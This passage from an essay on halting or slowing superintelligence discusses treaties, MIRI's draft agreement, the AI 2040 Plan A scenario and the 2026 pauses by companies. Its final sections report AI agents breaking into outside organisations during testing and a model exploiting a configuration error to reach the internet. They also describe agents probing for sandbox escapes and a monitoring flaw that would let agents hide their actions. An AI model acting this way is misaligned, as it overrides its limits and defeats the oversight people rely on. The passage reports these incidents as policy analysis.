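Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early call to stop in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* article of April 2000. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies by no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, including some in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

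Three years later, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin compared Joy's proposal with two alternatives in a mailing-list message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted. They could allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the position of the Singularity Institute and most people on the list. Or they could allow and regulate it, which he favoured.

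Hibbard thought a ban on AI was politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and nobody would agree on where to stop. Joy had been pessimistic for much the same reason. Hibbard also thought a ban was technically impossible, since outlaws would build AIs in secret unless technological progress stopped all over the world. But he thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, because powerful institutions would have reasons to cut corners, and one of their machines would probably start the Singularity.

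Under Hibbard's policy, designers would have to satisfy regulators that an AI's basic values were safe. AIs that passed could help check later ones, which people might no longer understand. He answered the objection that regulation would slow only the law-abiding by pointing out that an illegal project would have to hide its computers, staff and network connections. Meanwhile, a government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

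This is a good answer, but it undermines his case against prohibition. If secrecy slows an outlaw down enough for a regulated project to win, it also helps a government that wants nobody to win. But a ban has to hold for as long as superintelligence is dangerous, whereas a regulated project has to stay ahead only until it succeeds. Hibbard was also counting on the years or decades he expected between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give frightened voters time to demand action. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and hoped that the world would be more democratic and cooperative by then.

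A different objection is that stopping is dangerous. *Why safety is not safe*, which a user called rwallace posted on the website LessWrong in June 2009, begins with a story about a librarian a thousand years from now who reads in an old book about plans to reach the stars. People had stopped advancing without a war or plague to cause it, and nobody ever found out why. Eventually the brightening Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

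The post's historical example is the fleet of the Chinese admiral Zheng He, which sailed as far as East Africa in the 15th century. Chinese ships were arguably better than any in Europe, but by the following century the fleets were gone, for political reasons that historians still dispute. Europe kept exploring because no single ruler could stop it. Rwallace feared that a more united world would have no outsiders to carry on if it stopped. He also thought that the present might be humanity's only chance to settle space, and that more than fifty million people a year were dying for lack of better technology.

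Several readers replied that whether to hurry depends on how dangerous AI is. If the first powerful AI might destroy everyone, they argued, building it correctly matters more than building it soon, but if AI poses no great threat, stagnation may be the larger danger. They also disagreed about whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. One thought that miners without modern energy could never reach the remaining ores, and another answered that the ruins of an industrial world would be richer in metal than any natural deposit.

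The fleets are also evidence against Yudkowsky's truck analogy, because a rich and capable state gave up an important technology, so people can refuse one. But the refusal did not bind anyone else, and Europeans reached the Americas. Rwallace's warning applies best to a general halt in technology. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave people free to cure diseases and build spacecraft, though more slowly than they might with a superintelligence's help.

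### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term "transformationalists" for people who believe that AI will certainly transform the world (the strong form) or that it is likely to (the weak form). Vinge held the strong form by 1983, when he was surer that a Singularity would come than of how it would happen. Bostrom held the weak form, since he thought that current trends would probably continue and that superintelligence was probably feasible.

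Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the matter because the forecasts also depend on three assumptions: that intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, that very long stretches of history are a sound guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Exponential improvement requires new ideas to outpace bottlenecks, which are problems in one field that hold up progress in others. If bottlenecks outpace new ideas, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, it continues steadily.

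The evidence is mixed on whether bottlenecks will slow technological progress. One estimate that Fisher and Severini discuss is that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the world must double its research effort that often to keep progress steady. But an AI that could do research would add to that effort, perhaps much faster. Long-range forecasts have erred in both directions, so both sides should be cautious. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such curves, expected internet use to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

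Surveys of experts may not be independent evidence either. Bostrom relied on surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but most of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run, and people who think human-level AI is worth discussing are more likely to reply. The forecasts could still be right, and AI has improved quickly since the paper appeared, but agreement among enthusiasts is weak evidence that a Singularity is inevitable.

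Fisher and Severini's most important point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain to arrive have a strong reason to get it first.

In the game above, beliefs make no difference, because building pays whatever the rival does. They matter once an agreement makes cheating less attractive. Suppose both countries promise to refrain, inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret project in time, and a country that gets caught ends up with 1. Cheating on a rival who refrains is then worth 3 on average, less than the 4 for keeping the promise. If a country thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p*, it expects

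- 4*p* from refraining, and
- 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from building.

Refraining is better for a country when *p*, the probability that the other country also refrains, is more than one-half. Two countries that trust each other this much will keep the agreement. The same two countries, with the same technology, will race if each believes the other is certain to build.

Better inspection reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. If inspectors catch nine out of ten secret projects, *p* needs to be only about 28%. But even perfect inspection leaves the threshold at 25%, because a country that keeps its promise while its rival openly withdraws gets the worst outcome.

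### Two nuclear agreements

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in 1991, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's. New START later continued the arrangement with Russia. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses the two treaties to estimate how long such restraint can last. The arrangement lasted for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026.

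Alexander's other example is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which by his count barely lasted two years. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its terms. The United States left in 2018 anyway, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. The inspections had worked, but the agreement failed because one party no longer wanted it, a danger that even perfect inspection cannot remove in the game.

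Neither agreement is a close match for a ban on superintelligence. START allowed each side thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, whereas a single hidden superintelligence might be decisive. Nuclear powers also agreed to limit weapons they already had and understood, while a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up something that nobody has built yet and whose supporters describe its benefits as almost unlimited. Still, START shows that two governments that deeply distrust each other can restrain themselves for about thirty years, which is long enough for a good deal of research.

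### A limit, a halt and a slower climb

In *The choice before us* (2025), the last chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants hard limits in every country to keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level. He proposes to do this mainly by capping the computation developers can use to train and run a system, and by making them legally liable for the most dangerous systems. Companies could still build specialised tools for medicine and research. People could later decide to go further if they had strong guarantees of safety and had discussed the matter worldwide.

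The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has proposed a more detailed plan. It was founded to bring a Singularity sooner, but its staff now want governments to prevent one, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible.

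Its main limits apply to training, the process that produces a model, and are based on the number of arithmetic operations used. The coalition would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using the models they already had.

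To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at half that speed the set would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

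Better algorithms would gradually make those limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. After five years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is too few to need approval. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

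If a country defected, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues think that anything less than a worldwide agreement would fail quickly. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the rest of the world would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries stopped. They acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think an unrestricted race would concentrate more power in fewer hands.

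The value of the halt depends on what people do with it, because delay alone does not change the final odds. Scher and colleagues want to use the time for alignment research, the effort to make AIs pursue the goals people intend. The coalition would lift the limits only after that field had years of proven success.

The third plan would use more capable AIs to help with the same research. In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act just in time, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

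Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it assumes neither country trusts the other. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go to data centres that both sides can audit.

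In *ai 2040 transparency plan*, the two countries then stop all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. When training resumes, companies have to publish their algorithms, though they do not release the finished models. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when their AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put them to work on alignment.

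To deter open defection, the plan described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia, so each side would lose the computers it needed to win a race.

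| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The ability of the best AIs, under a ceiling that rises over time |
| Who checks | A coalition body, with the US and China also checking for themselves | Auditors from each country in the other's data centres |
| If someone defects | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Both sides lose their newest chips |
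| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | About a decade |

The choice between Plan A and a full halt depends largely on how long an agreement can last. Plan A says that people should prefer a full halt if they expect it to hold and if training more capable AIs early on would do little for safety. But it predicts that a halt would collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart in worse conditions. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AIs would be trustworthy or controllable enough to do alignment research for people. The nuclear record does not settle the question, since an agreement that lasted thirty years would give Plan A ample time, while one that lasted two years would be too short for either plan.

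Hidden chips are also a risk to Plan A. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would need about 67 times as long as the whole world to do the same amount of computing, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would take more than a decade to become a serious threat. But that country could also use the published algorithms. If these became three times as efficient every year, after four years the hidden chips could do more than all the world's chips can do today. The estimate of more than a decade is credible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have recently.

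Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two countries would still have to trust a good deal, including the first declarations of how many chips each has, the monitoring equipment, and the bodies that settle disputes. By the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist, yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Building so many data centres is also dangerous, because if the agreement collapsed and the chips survived, the next race would be faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that the expansion makes sense only if the threat to destroy the chips is reliable.

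All three plans challenge the claim of inevitability in the same way, by trying to change the incentives to compete. They are weakest at explaining why governments would want to begin. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and Plan A assumes an unusually wise American president.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies acted to pause AI development before governments did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for new safeguards: the break-in, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules class as "Critical". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI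 had paused its most advanced training and moved resources into safety. The main pause lasted two weeks.

A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access for models in training. The company also shelved another model it had planned to release that month, after worrying internal tests.

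During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents also discovered a serious weakness in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

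Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to accept outside evaluators, but the other two proposals require rivals to agree.

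These pauses are good evidence against the crudest version of the truck analogy. Two leading developers stopped important work, though no law required it, and resumed when they chose. A company that has done this knows which work it can interrupt and what it loses by stopping, which would be useful if a government ever ordered a longer pause.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone would hold back for years. OpenAI stopped after its systems had escaped its control, when continuing threatened the company as well as other people. Under a treaty, countries would have to refrain from building even when it still looked profitable and safe enough. The pauses were also short. If a Chinese company was about six months behind, two weeks used up only about a twelfth of the American lead, so nobody learned what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

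OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A rival government would be unlikely to accept such an assurance under a treaty. The repairs were meant to contain AIs, which is different from giving them goals that people can trust.

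### Washington and Beijing

Hibbard had expected that once machines showed real intelligence, frightened voters would make politicians regulate them. But in September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is Vinge's argument from competition, made by the leader of the country that was ahead.

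The same month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the plan to their May summit in Beijing and warns that suspicion over intentions, access and verification could easily derail it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting under the agreement would take place by November.

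The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American term does not imply that the talks are specifically about minds far beyond the human level. Both governments said that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that they would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

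On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, which would keep competing.

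None of this limits what either country may build, but it resembles the first stage of MIRI's treaty. That treaty would start with measures to build confidence and make each side's work more visible, because arms control has usually developed in that order. Two countries that tell each other about accidents may come to trust each other a little more, which in the game can be enough to change what they do. But a warning channel is also useful to countries that intend to keep racing, since it reduces the chance that one will mistake the other's runaway AI for an attack.
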